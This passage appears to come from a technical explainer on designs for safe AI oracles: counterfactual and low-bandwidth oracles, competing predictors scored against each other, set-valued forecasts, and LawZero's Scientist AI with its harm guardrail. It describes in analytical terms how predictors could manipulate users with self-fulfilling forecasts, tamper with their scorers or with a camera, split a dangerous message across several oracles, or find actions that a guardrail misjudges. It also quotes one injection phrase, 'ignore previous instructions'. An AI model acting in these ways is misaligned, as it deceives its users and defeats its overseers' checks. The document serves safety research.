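where R is the score and I_E is 1 if an erasure happens and 0 otherwise. Only erased answers earn anything, and an erased answer cannot influence F because nobody has seen it. Under a proper scoring rule, the oracle does best by reporting E[F | erasure], the average value of F if nobody reads the answer.

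*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of investors asking an ordinary oracle what a company's shares will cost in three months. The oracle might answer "zero". If investors trust the oracle enough, this answer bankrupts the company, and the oracle gets the highest score because its prediction came true.

A hypothetical example shows how erasure changes this. Without a forecast, the price in three months will average $100, with a standard deviation of $10. Publishing a forecast of $100 does not change that, but publishing a forecast of $0 ruins the company. The loss is the squared error, and each of the counterfactual oracle's answers has a 1 per cent chance of being erased.

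| Forecast | Expected loss, ordinary oracle | Expected loss, counterfactual oracle |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | 100 | 0.01 × 100 = 1 |
| $0 | 0 | 0.01 × (100² + 10²) = 101 |

The ordinary oracle gets its best score by making a forecast that ruins the company. The counterfactual oracle is scored only when nobody has read its forecast. In that case the company is still in business and a forecast of $0 would be wrong, so the oracle does best by answering $100.

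### A forecast for a world without the forecast

Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the design on 26 fictional companies. If nobody saw the forecast, the companies made profits of 25, 24, 23 and so on down to zero. If people saw it, a company made 70 per cent of that profit plus 60 per cent of the oracle's prediction. A small neural network learned only from cases where the forecast was erased, and its error fell to zero on those cases but not on published forecasts. For example, it correctly learned to predict 6 for a company that would have made 6 if nobody saw the forecast, but publishing that prediction raised the company's profit to 7.8.

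Once the network has learned this, every published forecast above zero is too low, because the actual profit is 1.3 times the prediction. The self-consistent forecast for the same company is 10.5, since 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5, but the counterfactual oracle will never output it, however well it learns.

Heitzig considers this a basic flaw. The answer describes a world where nobody reads it, so it doesn't apply to the reader's actual situation if the outcome depends on what the reader believes.

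For warnings, though, the world in which nobody hears the prediction may be the right one to predict. Holtman (2021), in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, notes that people who ask about future dangers want self-defeating predictions. Suppose the town's flood risk is 0.9 if nobody hears a warning. A counterfactual oracle answers 0.9. The volunteers hear the warning and turn out, and by the earlier formula the risk falls to 0.9 − 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. The right number for deciding whether to call the volunteers is 0.9, but the officer would be wrong to take it as tonight's actual risk.

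*Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions* (Armstrong, 2019) shows that the design does not need an oracle that pursues a reward. It also works with a program that simply predicts the next observation, if the program's input includes a special symbol meaning "this prediction will be erased". Operators can then get both kinds of forecast by running the program with and without the symbol. If it answered $100 with the symbol and $0 without it, they would learn that publishing the forecast could do a great deal of damage.

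### What erasure costs

The oracle learns only from questions whose answers are erased, and the people who asked those questions get no advice. With a 1 per cent chance of erasure, it learns from one question in 100, and a question about share prices takes three months to settle. Erasing more answers would speed up learning but withhold more advice. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest asking many questions at once, so that a single erasure yields many scores.

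The questions also have to be ones that an automatic system can score. If doctors ask whether a treatment will work and the answer is erased, they still have to try the treatment so that the system has a result to compare with the answer. The accuracy of this scoring limits how good the answers people read can be.

A second oracle can undo the design. If the investors respond to an erasure by asking another oracle the same question, the first may foresee this and predict what the price will be once people have read the second oracle's answer. This could also happen unintentionally. In an online discussion of the design, one participant imagined many firms running their own counterfactual oracles on one stock market. Each firm erases its own oracle's answers at random, but the other firms' answers still reach the market, so each oracle learns from a market that the others are influencing.

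Holtman's variant never actually erases an answer, so people can read all of the oracle's advice. The oracle learns a model of the world from ordinary experience and uses it to predict what would happen if people saw a blank screen. However, the model has to predict people's reactions to a blank screen without having observed them. Holtman suggests learning from occasions when people received answers to unrelated questions, which told them as little about the question at hand as a blank screen would.

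### The counterfactual oracle as supervised learning

Wei Dai argues in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* that the design is a form of supervised learning, in which a system trains on examples with known answers. An "erasure" means that the developers have picked the current question as a training example. It matters that they pick it at random after the oracle has answered, that the oracle's answer has no influence on the correct one, and that training continues for as long as people use the oracle.

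This reading clarifies what the design adds to training on old records. An oracle that would steer people if it could might recognise an old record, see that steering is impossible, and answer honestly. It cannot do that under this design, because it cannot tell a training question from a real one when it answers. If it forecasts $0 to try to ruin the company, then one time in 100 the forecast is erased, the company survives, and training corrects the error.

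Dai also thought Armstrong and O'Rourke had overstated the design's safety. An oracle may perform badly, perhaps dangerously, while adjusting to new circumstances. It might predict that someone hostile will one day control its training data, and so give answers that suit them. And training may not produce a system that cares only about its score on the current question.

The longest argument was about the automatic scorer, which has to be secure for the guarantee to hold. Dai had assumed it would be secure because it only measures the distance between two numbers. Alex Turner, another safety researcher, objected that the scorer is still a physical machine in the same world as the oracle, so making it hard to hack is another attempt to box a system that is "looking for ways to hurt you".

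Dai came to agree that there was a problem. One oracle might try to minimise the real distance between its answer and the truth, while another might try to minimise the number the scorer prints. The two behave identically until one finds a way to tamper with the scorer. Even the first oracle might try to change the truth to match its answer. Developers would need an oracle that minimises the real distance while ignoring its influence on the truth, which Dai called "a rather unnatural kind of agent". Another participant replied that gradient descent would not reward such an attack, so the worry is about what else training might produce by accident.

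The counterfactual oracle design therefore gives good protection if the oracle pursues exactly the reward its developers wrote down, but if the oracle has picked up some other aim, the only protection is the chance of catching a bad forecast among the erased ones.

### Answers from a short list

Armstrong and O'Rourke's other proposal, the low-bandwidth oracle, lets people read every answer but makes the oracle choose from a list of answers its operators consider safe. The list might contain only "yes" and "no". Or the operators might estimate the length of the shortest message that could do harm and allow anything shorter.

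For the stock market, the list could hold the names of 26 companies, and the question would be whose shares will do best over the next week. If the chosen company comes r-th, the reward is

R = (26 − r) / 25,

which is 1 for the best performer, 0.96 for the runner-up and 0 for the worst. The oracle can't talk anyone into releasing it by naming a company.

An oracle that can give only short answers can still move the market. If investors rush to buy shares in whichever company it names, it can name almost any company and be right. A single yes or no can start a run on a bank. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend the design only for "top answer preserving" questions, where the answer that would be best if the oracle stayed silent is still the best after people hear it. People have to judge for themselves whether a question qualifies, which requires knowing roughly how others will react.

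The low-bandwidth oracle can handle questions whose answers can't be scored automatically. Suppose a foundation wants to know which of several research projects will succeed. It can fund the oracle's choice and another project picked at random, then reward the oracle according to how much better its choice does than the random one. The foundation can judge the results by its own opinion, so nobody has to define success in advance.

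The oracle must care only about the reward for its next answer, or it could split a dangerous message across many answers that are each harmless. Several oracles could also split a message among themselves. Say the operators trust any message of up to five bits, which allows 32 answers, but their question has 1,024 possible answers. They could ask one oracle for the first half of the answer and another for the second half. This is safe if they can check the first half before asking for the second. If they can only check the two together, each oracle can supply half of a ten-bit message that gets both released.

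### Predictors that compete

*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) proposes changing how developers score the oracle's answer, rather than hiding or shortening it. The oracle first gives a separate forecast for each action the user might take. If a forecast affects the world only through the user's choice of action, it cannot affect what happens once that choice is fixed.

But a predictor can then lie about one action to get the user to take another. Hudson's example is an intensive care unit deciding whether to give a patient extra care. The patient has a 90 per cent chance of dying without it and a 20 per cent chance with it. Under the Brier score, where lower is better, a single predictor faces these options (the 95 per cent is an invented figure):

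| Forecast risk of death | Hospital's decision | True risk | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% without extra care, 20% with it | Gives extra care | 20% | 0.16 |
| 90% without extra care, 95% with it | Withholds it | 90% | 0.09 |

The lie scores better because a 90 per cent risk is more predictable than a 20 per cent one. Nobody will discover the lie, because the patient never receives the extra care. The hospital can check only the forecast of 90 per cent without care, which is accurate. Othman and Sandholm proved in 2010 that, with one predictor, no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can guarantee the right choice if the user always takes the action with the best forecast.

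Hudson's solution is to use at least two predictors and score each by how much it beats the others. With two, a predictor's score is its rival's loss minus its own. If both predictors are honest, both score zero whatever the hospital does. Making the patient's fate more or less predictable affects both losses equally, so neither predictor gains from it. An earlier paper, *Elicitation of Probabilities Using Competitive Scoring Rules*, also scored each forecaster against the average of the others, for uses such as betting and surveys.

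In the main version of the design, when the forecasts disagree, the hospital uses the most favourable one for each action. Suppose one predictor forecasts that 95 per cent of patients die with extra care and the other reports the true 20 per cent. The hospital then gives the care. The accurate predictor's expected loss is 0.16 and the other's is about 0.72, so the accurate one wins by 0.56. If both had given the false forecast, either could have gained the same advantage by switching to the true one.

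The main theorem generalises this. An equilibrium is a set of reports that no predictor can improve on by changing its own report alone. Hudson proves that, with two or more predictors:

- honest reporting by all of them is an equilibrium;
- in every equilibrium, the user takes the action they would choose if they knew the true probabilities, and every predictor forecasts that action honestly;
- no predictor gains by lying about the other actions.

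The proof uses the fact that every predictor's expected score in equilibrium is zero. Any lie that changed the user's choice would give some other predictor a way to score above zero, so the lie cannot be part of an equilibrium. Hudson also shows that, among scoring rules that treat all outcomes alike, only this zero-sum kind can work. Developers are therefore unlikely to create such an incentive by accident.

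The user never has to tell the predictors what a good outcome is. The user can also search many actions quickly by splitting them in half, asking what would happen if they chose only from one half or the other, and repeating the process with the half they prefer. About ten such comparisons would be enough for 1,024 actions.

### When the predictors know different things

The theorem assumes that all the predictors know the true probabilities, and Hudson explains in a companion post, *Safe Predictive Agents with Joint Scoring Rules*, that this assumption matters a great deal. Suppose one of the hospital's two predictors has no information and puts every risk at 50 per cent, so its loss is always 0.25. The informed predictor beats it by an average of 0.16 if the hospital withholds extra care and by only 0.09 if the hospital gives it. The informed predictor therefore has an incentive to get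 the care withheld, just as it would if it were alone. If the hospital averages the two forecasts, the informed predictor can do this by reporting a 95 per cent risk with extra care, because the average forecast is then 72.5 per cent with the care and 70 per cent without it.

Using two copies of one model would give them the same knowledge, but each copy has to treat the other's answer as fixed. A copy that assumes the other will always match its answer expects a score of zero whatever it says, so it has no reason to prefer the truth. Hudson regards ensuring that models treat each other's answers as fixed as an open problem and, after a long search, doubts that any scoring rule can guarantee honest answers from predictors with private information.

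Competition also does not prevent manipulation by a predictor that has goals other than its score. If it wants the patient to die, it may accept a lower score to bring that about. A predictor that can act in the world can also improve its score by changing the outcome. In an example from the discussion of Hudson's post, a predictor bribes the favourite in an election to drop out and then bets on somebody else.

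Hudson tested the method in a small simulation with eight actions and eight outcomes, using a training procedure that directly rewarded predictors for influencing the user's choice. Under ordinary scoring, forecasts for the chosen action became very accurate, but accuracy across all eight actions rose and then dropped sharply. The simulated user's results stopped improving at about the time of that drop. Under competitive scoring, both kinds of accuracy and the user's results kept rising.

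In another test, Hudson started with predictors that had already learned to manipulate. Competition between two slightly different versions of a model eliminated the manipulation faster and more completely than removing the reward for it. These experiments confirm that the incentive from competition works on small networks under ordinary training. Hudson puts more weight on the theorems because the systems that cause concern would pursue goals far more capably than the simulated models.

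The companion post also covers forecasts that aren't tied to an action, such as the chance that a bank will fail. One predictor publishes its forecast, and the others keep theirs hidden until the outcome is known. If self-consistent forecasts exist, the predictors will settle on one in any equilibrium, but they will have no preference among them. In the bank example, where both 0.50 and 0.98 were self-consistent, this removes the reason to announce 0.98 without creating a reason to announce 0.50. An accident of training could therefore determine which forecast is published, and so how likely the bank is to fail.

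### Answering with a range

To address this problem, Heitzig proposes that the oracle report a set of probabilities. A rule determines the set and leaves the oracle no discretion, so the founder's oracle would not choose among the self-consistent forecasts of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9 for her startup.

Let f(C) be the startup's chance of success if the oracle announces the set C. If the oracle declines to answer, the chance is the baseline f(∅), which is 0.4 in the example. Requiring the true chance f(C) to lie in C leaves the oracle with the same choice as before, because the set containing only 0.1 and the set containing only 0.9 both meet the requirement. So does the useless answer "somewhere between 0 and 1".

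Heitzig asks for more:

C = { f(C′) : C′ ⊆ C }.

The oracle's answer is a set of probabilities. If a reader narrows it to any part and acts on that part, the resulting chance of success will still be in the set. Every value in the set results from some such reading. The Knaster–Tarski theorem, a standard result about ordered sets, guarantees that a smallest set of this kind exists, and the oracle reports that set. If announcements don't affect the outcome, the set contains only one number, the ordinary forecast.

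The set can be built up step by step, starting empty. A reader may ignore the answer, so the set must include the baseline of 0.4. Announcing 0.4 discourages the investors and lowers the chance to 0.31, so the set must include 0.31 too. Announcing 0.31 lowers the chance to 0.23, and announcing "0.31 or 0.40" lowers it to 0.27. Repeating this process adds lower values, approaching 0.1, until the set contains everything from 0.10 to about 0.26, plus scattered single values up to 0.40. The set never includes 0.8 or 0.9, because the baseline is below 0.8, the tipping point between failure and success.

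A founder might reasonably want to know that 0.9 was possible. Heitzig also offers an even-handed version, which reports the smallest suitable set that includes the baseline and every self-consistent forecast. Here that set is the whole range from 0.10 to 0.90. Announcing it leaves the startup with a chance of success of about 0.41, which is within the range. The answer favours neither success nor failure, but it gives the founder very little information.

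The smallest set has a simpler form if the oracle may report only intervals. Let g(p) be the chance of success after the oracle announces the single number p. Heitzig's interval theorem needs two conditions:

- g is continuous and never falls as p rises;
- announcing a range never has an effect outside the range of effects that the single numbers in it would have.

Repeatedly applying g, starting from the baseline a, gives values that approach a limit p*. The oracle's answer is the interval between a and p*. The baseline a is what would happen if the oracle said nothing, and p* is where a reader would end up by repeatedly asking for an updated forecast.

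The startup as Heitzig describes it violates the second condition, because vague answers unsettle the founder and pull her chances back towards 0.4. If she responded only to the midpoint of the range, the theorem would apply and the answer would be 0.1 to 0.4. Flood warnings that bring out volunteers violate the first condition. A smallest set still exists in that case, but the theorem doesn't describe its shape.

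The method loses some precision even when the oracle has no choice between forecasts that it could abuse. The bank with calmer depositors had only one self-consistent forecast, 0.4. If its risk of failing is 0.2 when the oracle is silent, the interval theorem gives the range 0.2 to 0.4. A regulator who will certainly publish the forecast would learn more from the single figure of 0.4.

A fixed rule still leaves room for manipulation, because the oracle has to estimate f. If it put the startup's baseline at 0.85 instead of 0.4, the rule would lead to a higher answer, which under the midpoint assumption would be "0.85 to 0.9". Heitzig separates estimating reactions from selecting the answer. A network estimates how people would react to each possible answer, developers grade it only on accuracy, and a fixed search procedure then finds the set. This removes the reward for skewing the estimates,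 provided no training signal depends on which answer the search selects. The estimates are still hard to check, because people react only to the answer the oracle announces. Heitzig lists this as an open question, and nobody has yet tried the method on a trained system.

### The SmartVault test

None of these designs would save the diamond in the SmartVault, because the owner's oracle already has no incentive to influence anyone. It correctly reports the chance of good footage as 0.95 for a protective plan and 0.999 for a tampering one.

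A counterfactual oracle would report the same figures, because what the camera shows under a given plan doesn't depend on whether anyone reads the forecast. When the draw erases an answer, the vault carries out the plan and the automatic scorer compares the forecast with the footage. If the plan has put a picture of the diamond in front of the lens, the footage shows a diamond, and the scorer gives full marks to a forecast that predicted one.

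With a low-bandwidth oracle, the owner would number the plans and ask for the number of the one with the best footage. Seventeen bits are enough to pick one plan out of 100,000, and that plan may contain 10,000 commands. The owner would be safe if people had understood and approved every plan on the list, but that safety would come from the approval rather than the low bandwidth.

Heitzig's method gives a single number for each plan, 0.95 or 0.999, since announcing the forecast doesn't change the footage.

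Competing predictors could worsen the problem of misleading observations. Hudson's theorem guarantees that the owner gets the action whose predicted outcomes they prefer. If those outcomes are camera images, the owner prefers the plan that tampers with the camera, and the fast search helps find that plan among a vast number of others. In the companion post, Hudson treats misleading observations as a separate, unsolved problem and points out that a prediction free of manipulation can still mislead.

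The owner could ask for forecasts of the diamond's location instead of the footage, but someone would then have to check where the diamond was to score them. This is more practical with the counterfactual design, which scores so few answers that the owner could open the vault and have a jeweller examine the diamond each time. The examination would expose a picture in front of the lens or a clumsy fake, but not a fake good enough to fool the jeweller.

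*Decision-Relevant Predictions* (2026), a follow-up to the work on competing predictors, proposes a method meant to draw people's attention to whatever matters most for their decision. The method addresses the problem of eliciting latent knowledge in cases where people can understand what the AI points out. If the AI pointed out a screen in front of the camera lens, the owner would immediately see what was wrong with the plan. It would be much harder to point out tampering that relied on a fact about electronics that no human knew.

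## Scientist AI and its safety argument

The vault's owner needs an oracle that tells the truth about the diamond and has no reason to manipulate anyone. Scientist AI is the most developed current attempt to build one. It comes from LawZero, a nonprofit that Yoshua Bengio launched in Montreal in 2025. The main statement of Scientist AI's safety argument is the July 2026 paper by Bengio and colleagues. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), which announced the paper, compares the system to a scientist who reports the best explanation of the evidence and has no stake in what happens next.

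The core of the system is a neural network called the Predictor. It takes a statement y and a context x, both in ordinary language, and returns the probability that y is true. Separate code, called the scaffold, controls which queries go to the Predictor and which answers get released.

### Keeping claims apart from facts

A language model trained on human writing learns to continue a text as a person would, so it can pick up people's errors and aims. LawZero wants to use the same writing as evidence. Before training, a program rewrites each source so that the result is true even if the source is wrong. For example, "The Earth is flat" becomes a record that a certain society published that claim on its website in 2025. Such a record, which Bengio and colleagues call a communication act, includes the source, place and date. The program uses a plain factual form only for direct measurements,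 proved statements and the outputs of programs that someone has run.

Users can then ask about the world in the factual form, instead of asking what a person would say. The rewriting may also give some protection against hostile text. If a web page contains the words "ignore previous instructions", the Predictor receives a record that somebody wrote them, not an instruction to obey.

Few verified facts are available for training outside mathematics, computing and science. In an April 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Bengio said that the verified facts are mainly meant to teach the system the factual form, which it can then apply to psychology or politics, where most of the data are statements people have made. The July paper sets out what the rewriting must achieve but does not include a finished program for it.

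### Training on hidden causes

Training aims at a Bayesian posterior, the set of probabilities an ideal reasoner would hold after taking all the records into account:

P_n(y | x) = P_0(y | x, D_n).

D_n is the set of n rewritten records. P_0 is the prior, the probabilities before seeing any records, and it favours causal explanations with short descriptions. Nobody can compute the posterior exactly for so many statements, so the Predictor learns to approximate it. The training loss must be zero only when every answer matches the posterior. The paper lists the properties this loss needs but does not specify its exact formula.

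Most records do not show whether a claim was true, so whenever somebody claims X, training makes the system consider "X is true" as a possible cause of the claim. A second trained component, the Explainer, proposes other causes in words, for example that the speaker was repeating a rumour. The Predictor then assigns a probability to each.

Suppose a dam keeper reports heavy rain in the valley that has no gauge. In this invented example, the Predictor starts with a 30 per cent probability of heavy rain, and the keeper reports it 90 per cent of the time when it is there and 5 per cent of the time when it is not. The report raises the probability to

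(0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.05) ≈ 0.89.

If the keeper is an alarmist who also reports heavy rain on 60 per cent of the other nights, the probability rises only to 0.39. In both cases, the Predictor learns from the report without having to assume it is true or imitate it.

The Explainer also helps after training. If the flood officer asks whether the river will overflow, it might propose "It is raining heavily in the valley" as a relevant hidden fact. Suppose the Predictor gives this a probability of 30 per cent, and puts the risk of a flood at 60 per cent with heavy rain and 5 per cent without. The combined answer is 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.215, or 21.5 per cent. A direct answer of 5 per cent would contradict these figures, and the loss would penalise that. The officer can also read the proposed causes to see what the answer depends on.

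*The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), an overview of the design, argues that the Explainer doesn't have to be trustworthy itself and may sometimes produce misleading or self-serving arguments, as long as a neutral Predictor evaluates them.

### Publishing a forecast as an intervention

A truthful Predictor could still start a bank run. The design handles this by treating the publication of an answer as an action, just as closing the flood barrier is an action. The scaffold asks the Predictor what would happen if it published a given number q, and looks for a q that satisfies

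q = Q(y | x, do(publish q)),

where Q stands for the Predictor's answer. The right-hand side is the Predictor's estimate of the reaction function, so the solutions are the self-consistent forecasts. If there are none, the scaffold can choose a forecast that comes as close as possible.

If several forecasts are self-consistent, the scaffold chooses between them by a written rule that people can inspect. For the bank with self-consistent forecasts of 0.50 and 0.98, the rule might be to publish the one that leads to less predicted harm, presumably 0.50. Fornasiere and colleagues suggest choosing the forecast that commits least about the future. The system still influences the bank under either rule, but its developers have openly chosen the direction of that influence instead of leaving it to chance in training.

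Both rules depend on knowing how people would react to forecasts that nobody publishes. Fornasiere and colleagues say that answering such questions accurately is an open problem. Bengio and colleagues suggest setting up toy situations in which forecasts affect outcomes and adding the results to the training data. These examples could teach the general idea, but depositors may behave differently when their savings are at risk.

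### The guardrail

Before releasing an answer, the scaffold asks the Predictor whether doing so would make a specified harm H more likely. People describe H in ordinary language. The log-odds of a probability p are ln(p / (1 − p)), and the guardrail calculates

log-odds(H if the system publishes q) − log-odds(H if it stays silent),

counting any negative result as zero. It withholds the answer if the result reaches a threshold α. For example, if publishing would raise the risk of harm from 1 to 2 per cent, the result is about 0.70, and a guardrail with α = 0.5 would withhold the answer. Going from one chance in a million to two in a million gives almost the same result, so the rule responds to the relative increase in a small risk, however small the risk is.

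The comparison assumes that withholding an answer is the cautious choice. This is reasonable for a question about making a bomb, but people could drown if a flood warning is withheld. Bengio and colleagues say that such cases need a separate analysis.

A vague description of harm should make the guardrail more cautious, because the Predictor is supposed to spread its probability over the possible meanings. In the interview, Bengio presented this as an advantage over approaches that need a mathematical formula for harm. He considers such a formula essentially impossible to write for anything involving people and society.

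### Training without feedback from consequences

The guardrail's purpose is to assess consequences, but the Predictor's training must be consequence-invariant. It uses a fixed set of past records, and the effects of an answer, actual or predicted, must not count for or against a Predictor. Developers also must not choose between saved versions of the Predictor by their accuracy after release. This restriction would rule out the copying of high scorers that led Krueger and colleagues' systems to steer. Developers may add records of what happened after a forecast to the dataset for a new training run, where they count as ordinary evidence.

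The paper also defines consequence invariance mathematically, using a swap of future outcomes that are equally probable under the prior, with the past left unchanged. Training is consequence-invariant if it treats every Predictor and its swapped counterpart alike, so it cannot favor one of those outcomes over another.

A marker on a number line illustrates what this symmetry rules out. The marker starts at zero and moves one step left or right each turn. The Predictor announces a probability between ¼ and ¾ that the next step will be to the right, and the announced probability becomes the true one. To steer the marker to 10, a Predictor would announce ¾ whenever the marker was below 10 and ¼ whenever it was above. But left and right are mirror images here, so if a Predictor with the symmetry announces ¾ at position 5, it must announce ¼ at position −5, where the marker will then probably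 move away from 10. It therefore cannot steer the marker towards 10 from every position.

It could still pull the marker back to zero, because zero is its own mirror image. The symmetry therefore blocks only some kinds of steering, and Bengio and colleagues do not analyse how much protection it gives in realistic cases. They require the training process to be symmetric, but not each Predictor along the way, since an imperfect Predictor will make lopsided errors. They also concede that the symmetry is difficult to check from a system's behaviour.

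### The bound on dangerous Predictors

At the end of ideal training, the Predictor would match the posterior, which has no aims of its own. Real training stops short of that, and some imperfect Predictors might be dangerous. The paper calls a Predictor dangerous if using it behind the guardrail raises the log-odds of H by more than a limit A_safe, compared with a system that never answers. Its main theorem states that at every step of training,

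P(the Predictor is dangerous) ≤ C_bad · R_shell.

R_shell measures how common dangerous Predictors are among networks with random starting parameters, before training. If these networks are sorted into narrow bands by their loss, each band contains Predictors about equally far from the posterior. R_shell is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band.

C_bad measures how much training can increase the share of dangerous Predictors within a band. If that share starts at no more than one in a billion in every band, and training never multiplies it by more than 1,000, the probability of ending up with a dangerous Predictor is at most one in a million.

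Bengio and colleagues expect R_shell to be tiny because they consider only harms that require many coordinated errors. In their example, a mental-health chatbot gradually makes 100 healthy users severely ill by sending each of them 100 dangerous replies. The chatbot's guardrail would have to misjudge all 10,000 replies. If one Predictor in 100 made each error, and the errors were independent, the share of Predictors that made them all would be 0.01^10,000, or 10^−20,000.

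*Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* (Bengio, 2025) makes a similar calculation for the board game Go. If one move in 100 is good and a game takes about 100 moves, random moves have about a 10^−200 chance of beating a reasonable opponent. Yet computers play Go very well, because developers trained them to win. Rarity alone offers little protection if training searches for the rare thing, so the argument also needs C_bad to be small. Bengio and colleagues expect it to be, because consequence-invariant training does not reward causing harm. Dangerous Predictors could become more common only if they happened to share some other feature that training favours.

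In each band, the initial share of dangerous Predictors is at most R_shell, and training multiplies that share by at most C_bad, so the average share across all bands after training is at most C_bad × R_shell. This proof is short, and almost all the difficulty is in justifying its premises. The theorem assumes that C_bad is finite, but C_bad could still be so large that the bound exceeds 1 and rules nothing out. The paper argues that both factors should be small but doesn't prove this for any actual system, and it acknowledges that nobody can compute either one directly.

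Researchers could show that a proposed value of R_shell is too low by finding many dangerous Predictors in one band. Finding none would prove much less, because random networks almost never predict well, so researchers cannot simply draw a large sample of networks from the bands where training is likely to end.

The figure of 10^−20,000 also assumes that errors are independent, an assumption the paper uses only for illustration. A network's answers all come from the same parameters, so one wrong rule can produce thousands of matching errors. Suppose one Predictor in a million in some band has learned to rate a reply as harmless whenever a careful reader would think it harmless. If all 10,000 of the chatbot's replies look harmless to such a reader, this rule lets them all through, and at least one in a million Predictors in that band is dangerous. The paper acknowledges that its estimate would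 fail if harmful errors lay along directions in which many networks vary easily. Finding out whether they do requires evidence about real networks, beyond a count of the errors needed for a catastrophe.

A simpler argument avoids C_bad. If the posterior would be safe behind the guardrail, then a Predictor close enough to the posterior is safe there too. This argument covers only the end of sufficiently long training, whereas the theorem is meant to cover every step of training.

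### What the argument leaves out

An honest mistake can do harm without any coordination. One wrong answer about the valley is enough for the flood officer to leave the town in the flood's path, and the bound does not cover that. Danger in the bound is also measured by the posterior's own probabilities, so if the records contain no sign that the upstream dam is cracked, an answer that leads people to stay below it may count as safe.

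The guardrail checks answers one at a time, but many acceptable answers could add up to an unacceptable risk. The argument for the end of training therefore depends on the posterior being safe over the whole period of use, which developers would have to check for each harm and each way of using the system.

The safety argument also does not cover misuse. Fornasiere and colleagues suggest that a public version might need only two restrictions. Users could ask questions only in the factual form, and they could not ask how some agent would behave. The second restriction is meant to stop questions such as what an expert chemist would do to make a drug. Bengio and colleagues also leave out deliberately corrupted training data, interactions between several Predictors, and agents built on the Predictor.

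### Whether hidden causes escape the impossibility theorem

The theorem by Friedl and colleagues requires that training not distinguish between systems that do equally well on the training questions. If developers could meet LawZero's requirements, that condition would not hold, because the loss must be zero only for the posterior, including its answers about facts nobody has observed. An evaluation simulator that called the night dry when the posterior favoured rain would have a higher loss than an honest Predictor, so training would distinguish them.

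In practice, developers don't have the posterior's answers, so the loss can expose a wrong answer about a hidden fact only if it conflicts with the records or with other answers. Suppose a leaf blocks the rain gauge and the staff write that the night was dry, but the river has risen by morning. Rain explains the rise, but if the Predictor answers that the night was dry, something else must explain it. The design therefore uses evidence that training only on the staff's answers would not reward a reporter for using.

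But training also has to give the words their intended meaning. The Predictor might treat "It rained last night" as meaning "A careful investigator would conclude that it rained last night". The two readings agree on almost every verified fact, because careful investigators accept good measurements and proofs. The second reading can also be consistent, since an investigator who concluded that the night was dry would find another explanation for the risen river.

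Bengio and colleagues argue that the intended reading gives a shorter explanation of the data. A single fact about the weather can explain measurements and reports from many people in several languages, whereas a reading with a hidden second meaning must also describe that meaning. This is a complexity penalty like the one Christiano and colleagues examined, so it could fail if the system's concepts were hard to translate into human ones. Making the system reason in human language should reduce that danger. But its network may contain beliefs that never appear in that reasoning, so Bengio and colleagues do not claim to have fully solved ELK.

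In 2025, Bengio was asked which part of the programme might be hardest. He said that the meaning of a hidden variable could drift, and that he could not completely rule this out. He proposed tests that compare how the Predictor interprets statements with how an ordinary language model does. These tests would detect large changes of meaning, but might miss a change that appears only where people and language models are also wrong.

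Bengio also argues that safety does not require a full solution. The Predictor may omit something it has learned, but a confident answer should be trustworthy, and the guardrail can block anything uncertain. Future harm is always uncertain, so the guardrail would instead query the Predictor about the probability of harm. There is a definite answer, for instance, to whether the posterior probability is between 90 and 95 per cent. The July paper proves that unjustified confidence becomes rare with enough training, but the proof assumes that the Predictor's answers converge on the posterior for the questions people ask. If the Predictor interpreted "harm" as "harm an investigator would notice", it could be confidently wrong, and there would be no uncertainty to trigger the guardrail.

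The theorem and the bound can both be correct, because Friedl and colleagues rule out certainty under their conditions, while LawZero claims that a bad result is improbable. The bound also covers only dangerous Predictors, so it gives no assurance that the officer's oracle will be truthful about a blocked gauge.

### Cost, timing and early experiments

In his summary of the April interview, host Rob Wiblin reports that critics doubt the approach would be as technically solid in practice. They also point out that the leading AI systems are advancing so fast, and cost so much to match, that Scientist AI may arrive too late to matter.

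Bengio expects training a Scientist AI to cost about as much as training an ordinary model of the same size, because both use the same kinds of network and raw data. But a company that wanted an equally capable Scientist AI to monitor its existing agent would have to train two models, roughly doubling the computing cost. He thinks a guardrail could need less computing because it specialises in predicting harm. LawZero had raised about $35 million from philanthropy by April and hoped for hundreds of millions from governments, but a full-scale model would cost billions.

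Developers could save most of that money by fine-tuning an existing model, but they would lose the mathematical guarantees. The bound assumes that training starts from a random network, which is not capable enough to pursue a complicated goal. An existing model may already have learned to imitate human aims. Bengio thinks the cheaper version would probably still be an improvement.

Wiblin also raised the argument for patching today's systems. If quick fixes can lower the chance of disaster from 50 to 10 per cent, they reduce risk by four times as much as a perfect method that lowers it from 10 per cent to zero. Bengio answered that people should do both, since his project would cost a fraction of what the companies spend, and that an early guardrail could allow more time for the rest. This is a good reason to fund the work, but it doesn't show that the work will finish in time. In November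 2026, Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* still described the system as one that researchers were building.

The July paper reports no experiments. In April, Bengio described two kinds of experiments that LawZero planned. In the first, LawZero would train models with fewer than 10 billion parameters from scratch and compare them with ordinary models of the same size trained on the same data. In the second, it would fine-tune larger models and measure whether deception falls as fine-tuning continues, without a loss of ability.

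Bengio also described an early finding that most of the openly available models the team tried scored worse on standard benchmarks after a little fine-tuning on any data. He suspects that their developers had fitted them too closely to the benchmarks. A lower score after LawZero's training would therefore not necessarily mean that the training had made the model less capable.

The paper also proposes tests of its assumptions. Researchers could check whether the Predictor gives the same answer when they paraphrase or translate a statement, and whether it distinguishes "X is true" from "someone said X" on subjects where it has seen mostly claims.

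### Turning the Predictor into an agent

Bengio used to present Scientist AI mainly as a safe oracle, and said in April that he could have explained it better. Companies want agents, and he now plans to build one from the Predictor. The system would use the Predictor to estimate how likely each possible action is to achieve both the user's goal and a safety goal, and choose what to do based on those estimates.

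He acknowledged that a clever agent could search for actions whose danger the guardrail underestimates, much as users search for prompts that get past a chatbot's safeguards. This is the same problem as in the SmartVault example, except that it involves predicted harm instead of predicted footage.

His answer is to use one network for both jobs. The Predictor would estimate how reliable each of its answers is, and training would keep the agent from optimising heavily where the guardrail's estimates are uncertain. This should help when the network assigns low confidence to its wrong answers, but it would not stop the agent from choosing an unsafe action that the network rates as safe with high confidence.

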